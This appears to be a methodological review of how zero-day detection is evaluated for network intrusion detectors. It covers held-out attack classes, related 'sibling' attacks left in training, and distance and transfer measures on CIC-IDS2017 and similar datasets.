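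Detectors can fail even when the kind of attack is familiar. D’hooge, Verkerken and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Generalized Performance of Data-Constrained Supervised Machine Learning Models*, trained a separate model on each attack class of CSE-CIC-IDS2018 and tested it, without retraining, on the matching class of CIC-IDS2017, and also used two related datasets for denial of service. The three best models for each class lost less than 5% of their precision and recall on password guessing and both kinds of denial of service. On botnets, recall fell by 35% while precision stayed above 98%. On web attacks and infiltration, precision collapsed. The network changed along with the campaign, so these losses don't all come from the attacks.

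The 300 NSL-KDD test flows that Severo and colleagues counted as novel all belong to the four broad attack families that the training file covers, so the study's results concern new tools and techniques within known families.

A test on a new family leaves the whole family out of training. *Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) trained a random forest and LightGBM on CIC-IDS2017 without its botnet and infiltration traffic, and neither model detected any of the 159 held-out flows. The paper's explanation is that the botnet contacts its controller only occasionally and infiltration imitates ordinary web sessions, so neither looks like the floods and scans in training. However, 157 of the flows came from a single botnet campaign and only two from infiltration. The result also depends on the model and its threshold,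 since Zaro's random forest caught most of the same botnet's flows when that family was held out.

An attack that exploits an unknown vulnerability can still belong to a familiar family. Heartbleed is the closest example of a new vulnerability in CIC-IDS2017, but it is a poor test. The attack lasted 20 minutes, produced 11 usable flows and, according to the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's schedule, went to port 444, which is unusual for a web server. A detector that uses the destination port as a feature could flag Heartbleed from the port alone.

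### Separate labels for related attacks

Dataset labels usually name tools, so a researcher who removes one label can leave the same technique in the training data under another label. CIC-IDS2017 has five labels for denial of service: Hulk, GoldenEye, Slowloris, Slowhttptest and DDoS (distributed denial of service).

Ghosh, Jameel and El Gamal (2023), in *A Study on Transferability of Deep Learning Models for Network Intrusion Detection*, measured how much these labels overlap. They trained a neural network on benign traffic and one attack class, then tested it on each of the other classes. They left out Heartbleed, infiltration and SQL injection because these had too few flows.

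| Attack in training | Other attacks the network also detected |
|---|---|
| DDoS | Hulk |
| Hulk | DDoS |
| GoldenEye | DDoS, Hulk, Slowhttptest, Slowloris |
| Slowhttptest | GoldenEye, Slowloris |
| Slowloris | GoldenEye, Hulk, Slowhttptest |

In 11 of the 20 possible pairs, a detector trained on one attack also detected the other. For each of the five attacks, there were at least two others for which training on just one was enough to detect it. Holding out a single label therefore leaves several similar attacks in the training data.

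Ghosh and colleagues explain most of the pairs by how the attacks work. Slowloris and Slowhttptest are essentially the same attack carried out with different tools. Both open many web connections and keep them open by sending data very slowly. GoldenEye floods the server with requests but also holds connections open, so it resembles both the floods and the slow attacks. Hulk and the DDoS tool both overwhelm the server with traffic. For some pairs, detection transfers in only one direction. A network trained on GoldenEye detected Hulk, but one trained on Hulk did not detect GoldenEye.

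The study used all 78 features of the original dataset, including the destination port, which its feature-selection method picked for every pair examined. All five attacks targeted the same web server, which may account for some of the overlap. The original data also had the faults that Engelen and colleagues found in Hulk and Slowhttptest. But the matrix is still useful for choosing hold-outs, because a sibling in the training data raises the held-out score whether the resemblance comes from the attack method or from the test network.

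Holding out a family can easily leave a closely related attack in the training data. Zaro put the four single-machine denial-of-service tools in one family and DDoS in another, and all four detectors caught DDoS when it was held out. Zaro thinks a plausible reason is that DDoS resembles the denial-of-service traffic left in training.

Other labels in CIC-IDS2017 mislead in different ways:

- **Brute force** appears twice in the schedule, once for Tuesday's FTP and SSH guessing and once for Thursday's guessing through web forms. Holding out only Tuesday's attacks leaves the same technique in training.
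- **Infiltration** includes a port scan. After attackers compromised a Windows Vista machine on Thursday, that machine scanned the other computers on its network. A researcher who holds out Friday's port scans but keeps all the infiltration traffic may therefore still be training on port scans.
- **Cross-site scripting** and web password guessing sound unrelated, but in the original release both consisted largely of connections in which the attacker sent no data. A model can detect one after training on the other by recognising empty connections.

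Siblings are common in some datasets and almost absent in others. *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System* (2025) describes an experiment on CIC-ToN-IoT, a dataset with eight attack types. Each of eight computers received benign traffic and one attack type. Detection carried over from one type to another in 32 of the 56 possible pairs, with rates above 90% in 22 of them. On average, four of the seven other types helped detect each attack. Computers in federated learning combine their models without sharing data, so some of this transfer may come from combining the models.

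*Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks* (2026) reports almost no transfer between two attacks on a car's internal network that a person would put in the same family, spoofing. A model trained on fake engine-speed messages caught 99.9% of them but none of the fake gear messages. A model trained on the fake gear messages caught 99.8% of those and 0.1% of the fake engine-speed messages.

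### Grouping attacks by written description

One way to find siblings before training is to describe what each attack does and group the descriptions. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour kept by the US non-profit MITRE, provides a common vocabulary for this. *A Proactive Decoy Selection Scheme for Cyber Deception using MITRE ATT&CK* (2024) describes a tactic as the attacker's short-term goal and a technique as the general strategy for reaching it, and notes that some techniques have sub-techniques.

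MITRE divides *Endpoint Denial of Service* (2020), a technique under the tactic "Impact", by the resource that the attack uses up. A service exhaustion flood overwhelms a program such as a web server with requests. An application exhaustion flood repeatedly uses a resource-intensive feature of a web application. An operating-system exhaustion flood uses up the connections that the system allows, for example with half-open TCP connections.

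Hulk and GoldenEye fit the description of a service exhaustion flood, so a researcher testing a detector on an unseen technique would hold them out together. All the password guessing in CIC-IDS2017 fits the technique "Brute Force", which *MITRE ATT&CK Applications in Cybersecurity and The Way Forward* (2025) lists among commonly reported techniques.

Slowloris is harder to place. MITRE describes a simple web flood as relying on volume, while Slowloris sends very little traffic. But the detection advice in the same entry mentions excessive connections that use up a web server's worker threads, which fits Slowloris well. Researchers could reasonably group it differently, so a paper should state which grouping it uses.

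Combining the written descriptions with Ghosh and colleagues' results gives a list of what to remove for some common hold-outs in CIC-IDS2017.

| Held-out attack | Also remove from training | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SSH guessing | FTP guessing, web password guessing | Same technique, and the same tool for FTP |
| Friday's port scans | The scan within Infiltration | Same technique from another machine |
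| Slowloris | Slowhttptest, GoldenEye | All three keep connections open |
| Hulk | GoldenEye, DDoS | All three flood a web server |
| Any of the five denial-of-service labels, as a new family | The other four | Same aim |

When siblings are removed, the detector is trained on fewer attacks than one an operator would use. Researchers can report the held-out score both with and without the siblings in training, and the gap shows how much the siblings contributed. They should choose the grouping before they see any results, since trying several and keeping the best would inflate the score.

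Redino, Nandakumar and colleagues (2022), in *Zero Day Threat Detection Using Graph and Flow Based Security Telemetry*, defined zero-day threats as tactics or techniques new to threat researchers, and held out attacks that were "tactically and technically different" from the training attacks. They also held out unseen members of known families, such as different botnet infections, to check that the detector would not flag them as novel. Few studies include this second check, which tests whether the detector responds to a new technique or merely to new data.

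The design has two autoencoders. One trains on benign traffic and flags anything unusual, and the other trains on known attacks and identifies which of the flagged flows are new. The complete system averaged 83% precision and 63% recall when each of nine classes was held out in turn. Recall ranged from 28% for software that steals information to 92% for "interrogation".

The 63% is the share of new attack flows that the system recognised as new, so these figures are not held-out detection rates. A flow that it flagged as an attack but judged familiar counts as a miss, although an operator would still have received a warning.

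The choice of hold-outs also falls short of the principle because some of the nine classes overlap. Most are types of malicious software, such as ransomware, worms, botnets and remote-access trojans. Botnets and remote-access trojans both let an attacker control a machine remotely, and "command and control" is a separate class, so holding out one of these three can leave the others in training. Redino and colleagues also chose features by how well they worked on a held-out attack, which leaks information about the test into the model.

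Software can help with the grouping but makes mistakes. *Beyond Single Reports* (2026) tested programs that read reports of attack campaigns and list the ATT&CK techniques involved. Across three campaigns, 13 of the 65 techniques the programs wrongly listed (20%) had descriptions very similar to those of techniques the attackers used.

The larger limitation is that a written description, like a type name in NSL-KDD, does not show how an attack looks in flow data.

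### Kus and colleagues: 35 attacks on a gas pipeline

Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022), in *A False Sense of Security?*, tested how well human-defined attack categories predict what a detector can catch. They used network traffic recorded from a small gas pipeline system built for security research, with a pressure sensor, a pump and a valve. About 22% of the 274,628 packets belong to attacks, which are divided into 35 types in seven categories.

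They tested three detectors from earlier research: a random forest, a support vector machine (which draws a boundary between benign and attack data) and a BLSTM (a neural network that reads a sequence in both directions). They chose these partly because other researchers had reproduced their published results. They also asked the teams behind four other detectors for their code, but only one team replied, and it refused. They could not reproduce the published results of those four detectors themselves.

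Kus and colleagues ran two experiments. The all-but-one experiment was a leave-one-attack-out test on whole categories. In the only-one experiment, they trained on benign traffic and a single category, then measured recall on all the others. They repeated both with the 35 individual attack types and averaged every result over five different splits of the data.

The table shows the results of removing each category from training. Recall on Categories 3, 4 and 6 was above 90% when training included every category.

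| Category | Attack types | Recall on the category when removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple false sensor readings | 4 | Partly kept |
| 2. Complex false sensor readings | 7 | 55.8% (random forest), 39.6% (support vector machine) |
| 3. False commands that change a device's state | 5 | Below 30% for the random forest and BLSTM |
| 4. False commands that change settings | 12 | 2.2% (random forest) |
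| 5. False function codes | 3 | 100% (random forest), 99.9% (BLSTM), 54.1% (support vector machine) |
| 6. Denial of service | 1 | Below 30% for the random forest and BLSTM |
| 7. Reconnaissance | 3 | Partly kept by the random forest and BLSTM, 28.4% (support vector machine) |

The random forest caught 97.8% of Category 4 attacks after training on them, but 2.2% when they were left out of training. The abstract gives the lowest rate as 3.2%, which fits slightly better with the paper's largest stated drop, 94 points. Precision hardly changed, so someone who looked only at precision would have missed the drop in detection.

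Category 5 is the exception. Its attacks send unusual function codes. In Modbus, an industrial protocol, these numbers tell a device which operation to perform. Kus and colleagues suggest that the detectors still caught these attacks because the reconnaissance attacks in Category 7 also use codes that never occur in normal operation. For example, only the Category 5 attacks and one Category 7 attack use diagnostic code 0x08.

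The only-one experiment supports this explanation. The random forest and the BLSTM had high recall on Category 5 after training on Category 7 alone, and vice versa. The only other strong link was between the two kinds of false sensor readings. The link between Categories 5 and 7 was weaker for the support vector machine, which was also the detector that caught only about half of Category 5 when that category was left out of training.

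The explanation is therefore very likely correct, but Kus and colleagues did not test it directly. Removing Categories 5 and 7 together would test it. If recall on Category 5 then fell sharply, the shared codes would explain the earlier high recall. If recall stayed near 100%, the detectors would have learned to treat any unfamiliar code as suspicious, which would be real generalisation.

A random forest trained only on Category 1 detected 55.0% of Category 2, and one trained on everything except Category 2 detected 55.8% of it. The five other categories added only 0.8 percentage points, so nearly all of the "unseen" detection came from training on one related category.

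Attacks with the same label can pose quite different problems for a detector. In the experiment on individual attacks, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 are all labelled "Random Value Attacks" on the pressure reading. When Kus and colleagues held them out, the detectors still caught 1.1 and 1.3, but recall on 1.2 dropped sharply for all three detectors. They found that packets in 1.1 and 1.3 reported impossible pressures, such as 0 or 6.9 × 10³¹, while those in 1.2 mostly reported normal ones, such as 7.52.

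A random forest trained only on Attack 1.2 also caught other attacks in Categories 1 and 2, but training on those attacks did not help it catch 1.2. Kus and colleagues think that a model that has learned to spot false readings within the normal range can also spot those outside it, but not the reverse. Holding out the easier attack can therefore give a high score even if the detector would miss the harder one.

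Category 4 shows how the size of the held-out group changes the result. Its attacks come in pairs that tamper with the same setting, such as Attacks 4.1 and 4.2. When Kus and colleagues removed one attack type at a time, recall in this category usually fell only slightly, because the other member of the pair stayed in training. Removing the whole category cut recall to about 2%. Researchers could therefore claim good detection of unseen attacks or almost none, depending on which result they reported.

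Kus and colleagues concluded that the detectors had mainly learned signatures of the attacks in training. That is a fair reading for these three detectors, although the random forest also caught some unfamiliar function codes that the other two missed. The evidence comes from one small industrial system with regular packet patterns, so it does not show how large the effect would be on an office network. The method is easier to apply to other networks than the numbers are. The only-one experiment needs one training run per attack class, and it reveals related attacks that neither labels nor written descriptions would suggest.

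### When a similar hold-out is realistic

Removing siblings could make the test harder than real life. Jibunoh and colleagues found that most documented zero-day attacks followed familiar patterns once the attacker had exploited the new flaw. If future attacks mostly resemble past ones, a held-out attack with a close relative in training may be a realistic stand-in for them, and a test on an entirely new family may underestimate how well the detector would do in practice.

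The objection is partly right. A defender would benefit from a detector that recognises password guessing from an unfamiliar program, even if it misses everything else. But a related attack from the same benchmark, like the FTP guessing in the SSH example, is usually much closer to the training attacks than a real attack that reuses an old technique, because a real attacker would probably use a different machine and different settings against another target.

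An attack whose behaviour looks familiar in an incident report can also produce unfamiliar traffic. Two of the pipeline attacks shared a label, and the two car attacks both used spoofing, but detectors trained on one attack in a pair often missed the other. The incident reports therefore don't show how many zero-day attacks would resemble a detector's training data.

The expected detection rate on future attacks depends heavily on s, the share of those attacks with a sibling in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches 95% of attacks with a sibling and 10% of those without. Its expected detection rate is 0.95s + 0.10(1 − s), which is 78% if s is 80% and 35.5% if s is 30%. A test that holds out only attacks with siblings estimates the 95% but not s or the 10%.

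When a held-out attack resembles attacks in the training data, a researcher can claim that the detector catches some new attacks with similar recorded traffic, but not that it "detects zero-day attacks". The researcher should also name the resemblance. In the SSH example, the accurate claim is that a detector trained on FTP password guessing also catches SSH password guessing by the same tool in the same network. To claim more broadly that it recognises password guessing by new attackers, the researcher would have to hold out guessing by another tool, from another machine, against a service missing from the training attacks.

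## Measuring how far a held-out attack is from the training attacks

Labels and written descriptions do not reliably show how an attack looks in flow records, so a researcher who holds out SSH guessing also needs to measure how close it is to the attacks left in training. Four measures need only ordinary software. The Wasserstein distance compares classes one feature at a time, and a nearest-neighbour distance compares whole flows. A two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell two classes apart, and a transfer table shows which other attacks a detector catches after training on each one.

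### Wasserstein distance, one feature at a time

The Wasserstein distance measures how far one set of values would have to move to match another. Layeghy, Gallagher and Portmann (2021), in *Benchmarking the Benchmark*, used it to compare the benign traffic of five datasets, and they give a convenient formula for a single feature:

W(u, v) = ∫ |U(x) − V(x)| dx

U(x) is the share of values in the first set that are no larger than x, and V(x) is the same share for the second set. The distance is the area between these two cumulative curves. If both sets have the same number of values, it is simpler to sort both sets and average the gaps between values of the same rank, which gives the same result.

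Suppose four SSH guesses have mean packet sizes of 150, 150, 160 and 160 bytes, and four FTP guesses have 90, 100, 100 and 110 bytes. Paired in order, they differ by 60, 50, 60 and 50 bytes, so the distance is the average, 55 bytes.

To apply this to a held-out class:

1. Scale every feature with statistics from the training data, so that bytes and seconds become comparable.
2. Draw the same number of flows from the held-out class and from each training attack class.
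3. Compute the distance for every feature and every pair of classes.
4. Do the same for two campaigns of one attack, or for the earlier and later halves of a single campaign. This shows how large a distance arises when nothing new has happened.
5. Report the distances for individual features as well as their average.

The choice of scaling can change how far apart two attacks appear. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that every SSH guess lasts one second less than the matching FTP guess. If the training flows last between 0 and 120 seconds, scaling durations to a range of 0 to 1 shrinks that distance to about 0.008. Dividing by a standard deviation of 4 seconds gives 0.25 instead. With the first method, a few very long flows can make two quite different classes look alike.

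The measure also does not account for combinations of features. For example, one attack's flows might be either short with small packets or long with large packets, while another's are either short with large packets or long with small packets. If each attack's flows are split equally between its two kinds, every single-feature distance is zero, even though no flow of one attack resembles any flow of the other.

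### What Sarhan and colleagues' distances measure

Sarhan and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance to explain why their models caught some held-out classes of UNSW-NB15 and missed others. In each run, they compared the whole training set with the whole test set on every feature and averaged the distances. The average was 1.0 for Generic, 0.5 for Exploits and Fuzzers, and about 0.2 for the other six classes. They concluded that classes with high averages are harder to detect because their features differ from those of the training attacks.

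However, this comparison mixes the distance with the size of the class. The test set contains the held-out class and the training set does not. Let p be the class's share of the test set, H(x) its cumulative curve for one feature, and R(x) the curve for all the other test flows. The curve for the whole test set is a weighted average:

V(x) = p·H(x) + (1 − p)·R(x)

If the training set is a random sample of the same mix of other traffic, its curve U(x) equals R(x) apart from chance variation. Subtracting gives V(x) − U(x) = p·[H(x) − R(x)]. The area between the curves is then

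W(training set, test set) = p × W(held-out class, everything else)

Suppose two classes both lie 0.6 from everything else. If one makes up 5% of the test set and the other 0.05%, their values are 0.03 and 0.0003. The larger class seems a hundred times as unusual, although both are equally far away.

Generic, Exploits and Fuzzers, the classes with high values, are also the three largest attack classes in UNSW-NB15. Sarhan and colleagues do not give the size of each class in their test sets, but the share of attacks in each set can be calculated from the results they publish for each run. It is (e − f) / (m − f), where e is the error rate, f the false-positive rate and m the share of attacks missed. The table gives the shares calculated from the random forest's results.

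| Held-out class | Reported distance | Attacks as a share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 1.0 | 7.5% |
| Exploits | 0.5 | 7.8% |
| Fuzzers | 0.5 | 7.1% |
| Reconnaissance | about 0.2 | 6.3% |
| Denial of service | about 0.2 | 5.5% |
| Worms | about 0.2 | 4.7% |

The share of attacks in the test set, p, rises when the held-out class is large, probably because Sarhan and colleagues include every flow of that class but only a portion of each other class. This would make p larger for the big classes than an ordinary split would.

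Generic has twice the value of Exploits even though their test sets have similar shares of attacks, so size does not explain the whole difference. Generic probably does lie farther from the other traffic. But at least 92% of that other traffic is benign, so the value mostly reflects how far a class lies from benign traffic. Attacks far from benign traffic should be easier to catch, which may be why the neural network caught 96% of Generic when it was held out, although the random forest caught only 59%. Exploits and Fuzzers both have a value of 0.5, yet both models caught at least 90% of Exploits and at most about 20% of Fuzzers.

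The explanation fits the NetFlow version of the dataset better. There, Exploits (1.0) and Fuzzers (0.9) stand out, and both models detected a smaller share of these two classes than of any other. But these classes are again large. By the same calculation, attacks make up 6.9% of the test set in the Exploits run and 6.0% in the Fuzzers run, compared with 4.0% for Worms. Holding out a large class also removes many of the attack examples from training, which could lower the detection rate even if distance had no effect.

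The reported values also do not fit the formula. Sarhan and colleagues scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, so no distance on a single feature can exceed 1. The distance between the training and test sets cannot exceed p, which is below 0.08 in every run on the original features. Yet the highest reported value is 1.0 for both versions of the dataset, which suggests that they divided each set of averages by its maximum.

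Dividing by the maximum would not explain the floor of about 0.2, because the Worms class is tiny and its value should be almost zero on any scale. The floor could arise if the training set already differed from the rest of the test set, for instance because the two were not random samples of the same traffic. Sarhan and colleagues do not report how they drew the two sets, so readers cannot subtract the floor.

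A researcher can avoid these problems by comparing the held-out class alone with each training attack class alone, which removes p from the result. The distance to benign traffic is also worth reporting, as a separate number.

### Distance to the nearest training attack

A nearest-neighbour distance takes all the features of a flow together. For a held-out flow x and a set of flows S, it is the distance from x to the closest member of S:

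d(x, S) = min over s in S of √[(x₁ − s₁)² + (x₂ − s₂)² + … ]

The subscripts number the scaled features. A single distance means little without something to compare it with. El Mahdaouy and colleagues list variation within a class and separation between classes among the three dimensions of a dataset's diversity, and both are useful for this comparison. The researcher computes three medians over the held-out flows: the distance to the nearest training attack, to the nearest flow of the same attack from another campaign, and to the nearest benign flow.

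The table gives invented values for three cases.

| Held-out attack | Same attack, another campaign | Nearest training attack | Nearest benign flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH guessing, with FTP guessing in training | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| SSH guessing, with all other guessing removed | 0.10 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
| Flood from an unfamiliar tool | 0.30 | 0.90 | 4.00 |

With FTP guessing in training, SSH guesses are only twice as far from the nearest training attack as from another run of SSH guessing, which is typical of sibling attacks. After the researcher removes all other guessing from training, the nearest training attack is 15 times as far away as another run, and benign traffic is closer than any training attack. SSH guessing is harder to detect in this second case. The flood is three times its own spread from the nearest training attack but much farther from benign traffic, so a detector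 may catch it only because all traffic in that direction is hostile.

The samples have to be the same size, because the distance to the nearest member of a set shrinks as the set grows. A million benign flows will almost always include one close to any attack, whereas 500 may not. Flows from the same campaign also cannot be used to measure the spread within a class, because near-copies would make that distance almost zero and every other class would look remote. In CIC-IDS2017, SSH guessing comes from one campaign. Comparing its earlier and later halves is a poor substitute for comparing separate campaigns, and the researcher should treat the resulting ratio as too high.

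Flow records often contain several versions of one quantity, such as the mean, maximum and total packet size. A plain distance counts a difference in packet size once for each version. Researchers can keep one feature from each such group, provided they choose it before looking at any detection rates.

### A classifier that tries to tell two classes apart

A more flexible measure comes from statistics. If two samples come from the same distribution, no classifier can tell them apart better than by guessing. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, turned this idea into a five-step procedure, which works for a held-out class and its closest training class:

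1. Take the same number of flows from each class, and label one class 0 and the other 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into a training part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier on the training part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the n flows in the test part.
5. Compare that accuracy with chance. If the classes are identical, accuracy follows roughly a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

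Suppose a researcher takes 1,000 SSH guesses and 1,000 FTP guesses and keeps half of them for testing. With n = 1,000 test samples, the standard deviation is √(1/4,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so if the two classes were identical, a classifier's accuracy would fall between 46.9% and 53.1% about 95% of the time. An accuracy of 54% would indicate a real but tiny difference. With enough flows, almost any two attacks differ significantly, so the accuracy is more informative than the significance test.

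The accuracy also limits how much a detector's results on the two classes can differ. Suppose a detector flags a share D₁ of the training class and a smaller share D₂ of the held-out class. A researcher could use the detector itself as the classifier, guessing "training class" for every flagged flow and "held-out class" for the rest. With equal numbers, that guess would be right for a share (D₁ + 1 − D₂)/2 of the flows. If the best possible classifier has accuracy a, the detector cannot do better, and so

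D₁ − D₂ ≤ 2a − 1

At an accuracy of 54%, the detection rates can differ by at most 8 percentage points. A detector that catches 99% of FTP guesses must then catch at least 91% of SSH guesses, so the researcher could have predicted its high "zero-day" result without running the test. At an accuracy of 96%, the limit is 92 points, which would allow the same detector to catch as few as 7% of SSH guesses.

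Low accuracy is therefore strong evidence that the held-out attack is not new, but high accuracy is only weak evidence that it is. For example, a classifier might perfectly separate SSH password guessing from FTP password guessing just because the servers send replies of different lengths. A detector could still flag both, because both consist of brief, failed logins.

The limit applies to the best possible classifier, so a researcher whose weak model reaches 54% where a better one would reach 80% will underestimate the difference. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) notes that the test is valid with any classifier, so researchers can use a strong one. It also suggests adjusting the classifier's cut-off, because a model that minimises total errors can fail when one group is much larger. With 9,000 Hulk flows and 1,000 GoldenEye flows, a classifier that always answered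 "Hulk" would be right 90% of the time. Using samples of equal size avoids this problem.

The test is poorly suited to rare attacks. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that the method is unsuitable for small datasets because only part of the sample can go into the final measurement. CIC-IDS2017 has 11 usable Heartbleed flows. Comparing them with 11 flows from another attack, and using half of the 22 to train the classifier, leaves 11 for testing. The classifier would have to label at least nine correctly to beat chance at the usual 5% level. If its true accuracy were 75%, it would do so less than half the time.

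The chance calculation also assumes that flows are independent, but flows from one campaign are not. A classifier might separate two runs of the same tool only because the network speed differed. If a dataset has two campaigns of one attack, the researcher should run the same test on them for comparison. If those campaigns give 90%, then 95% for SSH against FTP is little evidence of novelty. The features the classifier relied on most show where the two classes differ. If the most important one is a timestamp or a port, the researcher should remove it and repeat the test.

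### Transfer tables

The most direct way to find a sibling is to check whether training on one attack helps a detector catch another. The researcher trains one model per attack class, each time on benign traffic and that class only, and sets each threshold to allow the same false-positive rate. T(i, j) is the share of attack j's flows that the model trained on attack i flags:

T(i, j) = flagged flows of attack j / all test flows of attack j

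Kus and colleagues produced a table of this kind for their gas pipeline in their only-one experiment. The next table is an invented example that gives detection rates for three attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Trained on | FTP guessing | SSH guessing | Hulk |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTP guessing | 99% | 88% | 2% |
| SSH guessing | 41% | 99% | 1% |
| Hulk | 0% | 0% | 100% |

For a researcher who plans to hold out SSH guessing, the relevant figures are in the SSH column, which shows how much of it a detector catches after training on each other attack. A detector trained on FTP guessing catches 88% of SSH guessing, so FTP guessing is a sibling to remove from the training set. The SSH row shows how well a detector trained on SSH guessing catches other attacks, and those figures can be very different. Holding out FTP guessing would be the harder test here, because a detector trained on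 SSH guessing catches only 41% of it.

A column of low numbers does not prove that an attack has no siblings. A model trained on two attacks together may detect a third that it would miss if trained on either alone, for instance if it learns about short flows from one and repeated connections from the other. The only way to check this is to remove suspected siblings in groups and retrain.

### Transfer studies on CIC-IDS2017

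Three studies by the same group at Purdue University computed such tables for CIC-IDS2017, all using the same 11 attack classes, which give 110 ordered pairs. In the first, from 2023, Ghosh and colleagues found the large overlap between the five denial-of-service labels.

They also looked for an explanation in the features. For several pairs, they combined both attacks, compared them with benign traffic, and counted how many features a selection algorithm kept. It kept four for GoldenEye and DDoS, six for GoldenEye and Hulk, and nine for GoldenEye and Slowloris. It kept more for pairs without transfer, with 21 for GoldenEye and the botnet and 24 for GoldenEye and FTP guessing. Transfer may therefore be easier when a few shared features separate both attacks from benign traffic. But the method treats both attacks in a pair alike, so it cannot explain why a detector trained on GoldenEye detected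 Hulk but one trained on Hulk did not detect GoldenEye.

The 2023 paper does not give a number for when an attack counts as transferring. Ghosh, Jameel and El Gamal (2024), in *Improving Transferability of Network Intrusion Detection in a Federated Learning Setup*, and its 2025 successor, *Developing a Transferable Federated Network Intrusion Detection System*, set the bar at an "attack accuracy" of 70%. This is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign flows that pass without an alert. A pair therefore qualifies when

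detection rate ≥ 40% + false-positive rate

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a model can miss 59% of the attack's flows and still count as having transferred. A model that detects every attack flow but raises false alarms on 60% of benign flows also counts. A "yes" in such a table shows that two attacks have something in common, but the model may still perform too poorly to use as a detector.

The two later papers also varied the training set-up. In the federated set-ups, each of 11 computers trained on one attack and shared only its model. Some versions resampled the attack flows until these made up half the training data, and some replaced each flow with the average of three consecutive flows.

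| Set-up | Pairs that transferred, 2024 | Pairs that transferred, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| One central model per attack | 17 | 13 |
| Federated | 2 | 5 |
| Federated, attacks resampled | 22 | 22 |
| Federated, flows averaged | 14 | 14 |
| Federated, resampled and averaged | 31 | 31 |

Across the five set-ups in the 2024 study, 45 of the 110 pairs transferred at least once, and 23 of these did so in only one set-up. Only the Hulk-to-DDoS pair transferred in all five. A single transfer table can therefore miss many related attacks, and a researcher who finds an empty column should try at least one other set-up before concluding that an attack is unrelated to the others.

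The two papers used the same dataset, the same division of the data and practically the same cut-off, but their counts differed, with 17 and 13 pairs for the central models and 2 and 5 for the plain federated ones. The difference probably comes from changes to the network or from random variation in training.

The 2025 study reached its highest count, 37 pairs, when it used only 25% of the data for training and averaged flows in groups of five. Replacing the network with an autoencoder reduced the count from 33 to 24, and five of the attacks, when used for training, no longer led to the detection of any other. Cutting the training share from 80% to 5% raised the count from 30 to 36, but detection of the attack each computer had trained on fell from 99.6% to 95.9%. A model that fits its training attack less closely may detect more of the others.

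The strongest asymmetry involved Slowloris, a denial-of-service tool. Across all set-ups in 2024, detectors trained on Slowloris detected seven other attacks, but Slowloris was detected only after training on one of two other attacks. In the best run of 2025, detectors trained on Slowhttptest detected six other attacks, the most for any training attack. Port scans were the easiest to detect, since training on any of seven other attacks was enough.

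The result for port scans is hard to reconcile with Zaro's experiment. When Zaro held out port scans and trained on all five remaining families, the random forest caught 48% of them, XGBoost 10% and the two neural networks 6–7%. Zaro used the corrected release, without duplicates or port numbers, and a false-positive rate of 1%. The Purdue group used the original release and the 70% cut-off. How hard it is to detect unseen port scans in CIC-IDS2017 thus depends on the features, the version of the data and the threshold.

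### The same attack can be new to one detector and not to another

Zaro's results for held-out denial of service depended heavily on the detector, even though all four models trained on the same families and used thresholds meant to flag 1% of benign flows.

| Held-out family | Random forest | XGBoost | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
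| DDoS | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Password guessing (FTP and SSH) | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |

The two neural networks missed nearly all of the denial-of-service flows, but the two tree-based models did not, even though the flows were equally far from the training flows for all four models. A fixed distance between two sets of flows cannot explain this difference, because what a model learns from its training attacks determines which differences between flows affect its predictions. For example, a decision tree that splits only on connection duration will treat two floods of equal duration as identical, even if their packet sizes differ enormously.

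The distance depends just as much on the features, so an attack has no single degree of novelty. If the records include the destination port, SSH password guessing on port 22 and FTP password guessing on port 21 are easy to tell apart. Without the port, the remaining differences may be small. When Sarhan and colleagues switched to NetFlow features, Generic no longer had the highest distance.

Some researchers create "unseen" attacks by altering known ones, and Zaro tested how far this takes a flow from the training data. The experiment changed only the 42 features that an attacker could influence, such as the size and timing of packets sent. The largest change meant to be realistic would roughly double a typical feature, and every model still caught more than 90% of the attack flows altered this way. On held-out families, the average detection rate fell to 76.2% for the random forest, 40.2%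 for XGBoost, 25.8% for the convolutional network and 22.8% for the transformer.

The models also detected most flows blended from two different known families. The random forest caught 94.8% of them and the transformer 70.6%. Blends lie between attacks that the model has trained on, and altered flows lie right beside one. In both cases the researcher has chosen a short distance in advance. XGBoost and the random forest were equally good on altered flows, at 99.7%, but the random forest caught almost twice as much of the held-out families, so a buyer could not have chosen between them from a test on nearby flows.

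### Why the definition has to come before the score

Even if novelty depends on the detector, the detector's own output on the test flows should not decide which attacks count as novel, because that fixes the detection rate regardless of how good the detector is. The detection rate on novel attacks is the number of novel flows flagged, divided by all novel flows. If a flow counts as novel only when the detector fails to flag it, the rate is zero for every detector. If a flow counts as novel only when the detector marks it as an unfamiliar attack, the rate is always 100%.

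A milder form of this mistake, and an easier one to make, is to use the detection rates to choose which held-out classes to report. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector catches at least 90% of the attacks in each of four held-out classes and under 10% in each of two others. After seeing the results, its developers decide that the two failures were "too different" to be a fair test and report the average for the other four. A critic of the method could just as easily call those two the only truly new attacks and report the average for them.

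In *A Cross-Dataset based Zero-Day Intrusion Detection System by Integrating Siamese Network*, Hossain, Turja and colleagues (2026) show the problem that arises when a distance, rather than a detector, is used to identify zero-day attacks. Their method compares anomalies from two datasets, and their evaluation uses an 80th-percentile cut-off. This would label about a fifth of any collection of flows as zero-day attacks, even if every flow came from a known attack. They also used the same distance to select the flows on which they trained the system's decision-making part. The reported zero-day detection rate of 93.94% therefore measures how well the system reproduces a cut-off in its own distance measure.

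In their own check of the distance, the best of the three versions they tried had an AUROC of 0.505, practically the same as random guessing. They attribute this to the imbalance between attack and benign flows, but AUROC does not depend on how many flows each group has.

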